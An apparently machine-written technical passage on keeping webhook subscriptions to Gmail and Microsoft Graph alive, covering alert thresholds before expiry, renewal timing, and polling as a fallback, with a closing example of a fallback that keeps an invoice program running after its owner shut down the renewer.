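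Security companies also depend on platforms to deliver events. DoControl's *Google events delay* (2024) describes a disruption to the events the security-monitoring company received from Google. Its engineers had a workaround by the end of 10 July, but updates were still slightly delayed. They reported a fix on 18 July and closed the incident ten days later. Google told DoControl that other customers had reported similar problems.

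### Alerts before expiry

An alert can catch a broken renewer while there is still time to fix it. If a subscription has lifetime L and the renewer runs every r, the time left should never fall much below L − r. Once it does, a renewal is overdue:

| Subscription | L | r | Send an alert when the time left falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail watch | 168 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| Copilot interactions | 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
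| Outlook messages, with data | 24 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

The threshold should be slightly lower, so that a renewal a few minutes late doesn't cause a false alarm. The Copilot team would still have almost two days to repair the renewer.

An alert just before expiry is much less useful. The status check in Unique's connector reports a subscription as "active" until 15 minutes before it expires. If renewals had stopped the previous day, someone relying on that status would have only those 15 minutes to notice.

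The alert should run on a different machine from the renewer, or one crash could stop both. On Graph, the alert can look up the subscription's current expiry date. Gmail's documentation doesn't describe a way to do this, so the alert has to use the date the renewer saved after its last successful request.

A reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Microsoft Graph webhook subscriptions stop working* recommends renewing a subscription about halfway through its lifetime and not relying only on lifecycle notifications. For a Copilot subscription, that means every 36 hours. A fixed 36-hour timer allows only one attempt before expiry, so a single error like Babar's could end the subscription. The renewer should therefore retry soon after a failure.

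None of this detects a live subscription that has gone silent. In Melendez Armella's case, the expiry date was fine.

### Polling as a fallback

Polling works whether the subscription has lapsed or has only stopped delivering notifications. Google advises Gmail developers to request the list of changes after a period without notifications. Microsoft recommends combining notifications with delta queries, so that each notification prompts the program to fetch everything that has changed since its last query. A later notification can make up for one that was lost. If notifications stop completely, the program still needs a timer to start the query.

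Polling can also show where a fault lies. In *Google Drive webhooks only send the initial sync, never update*, a developer received no change notifications, but a direct request to Drive returned the changes, so the program still had access to the data and only the notifications had failed.

Polling can be infrequent when it's only a fallback. If the accountant's program checks once an hour, it sends 24 requests a day instead of the 1,440 for checking every minute, and a missed notification delays an invoice by about an hour at most. For a Copilot monitor that requests each employee's interactions separately, hourly checks on 500 employees would take at least 12,000 requests a day. The team might check less often, or only when unusually few notifications had arrived.

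The same fallback can keep a program working after someone meant it to stop. Suppose the accountant's office program renews the Gmail watch, while her cloud server handles the invoices. The server follows Google's advice to poll when notifications stop. She shuts down the office program, and the watch lapses about a week later. The server then starts checking Gmail for changes every hour. It keeps finding and paying invoices, up to an hour later than before, until she stops the server or withdraws its access to her mailbox.
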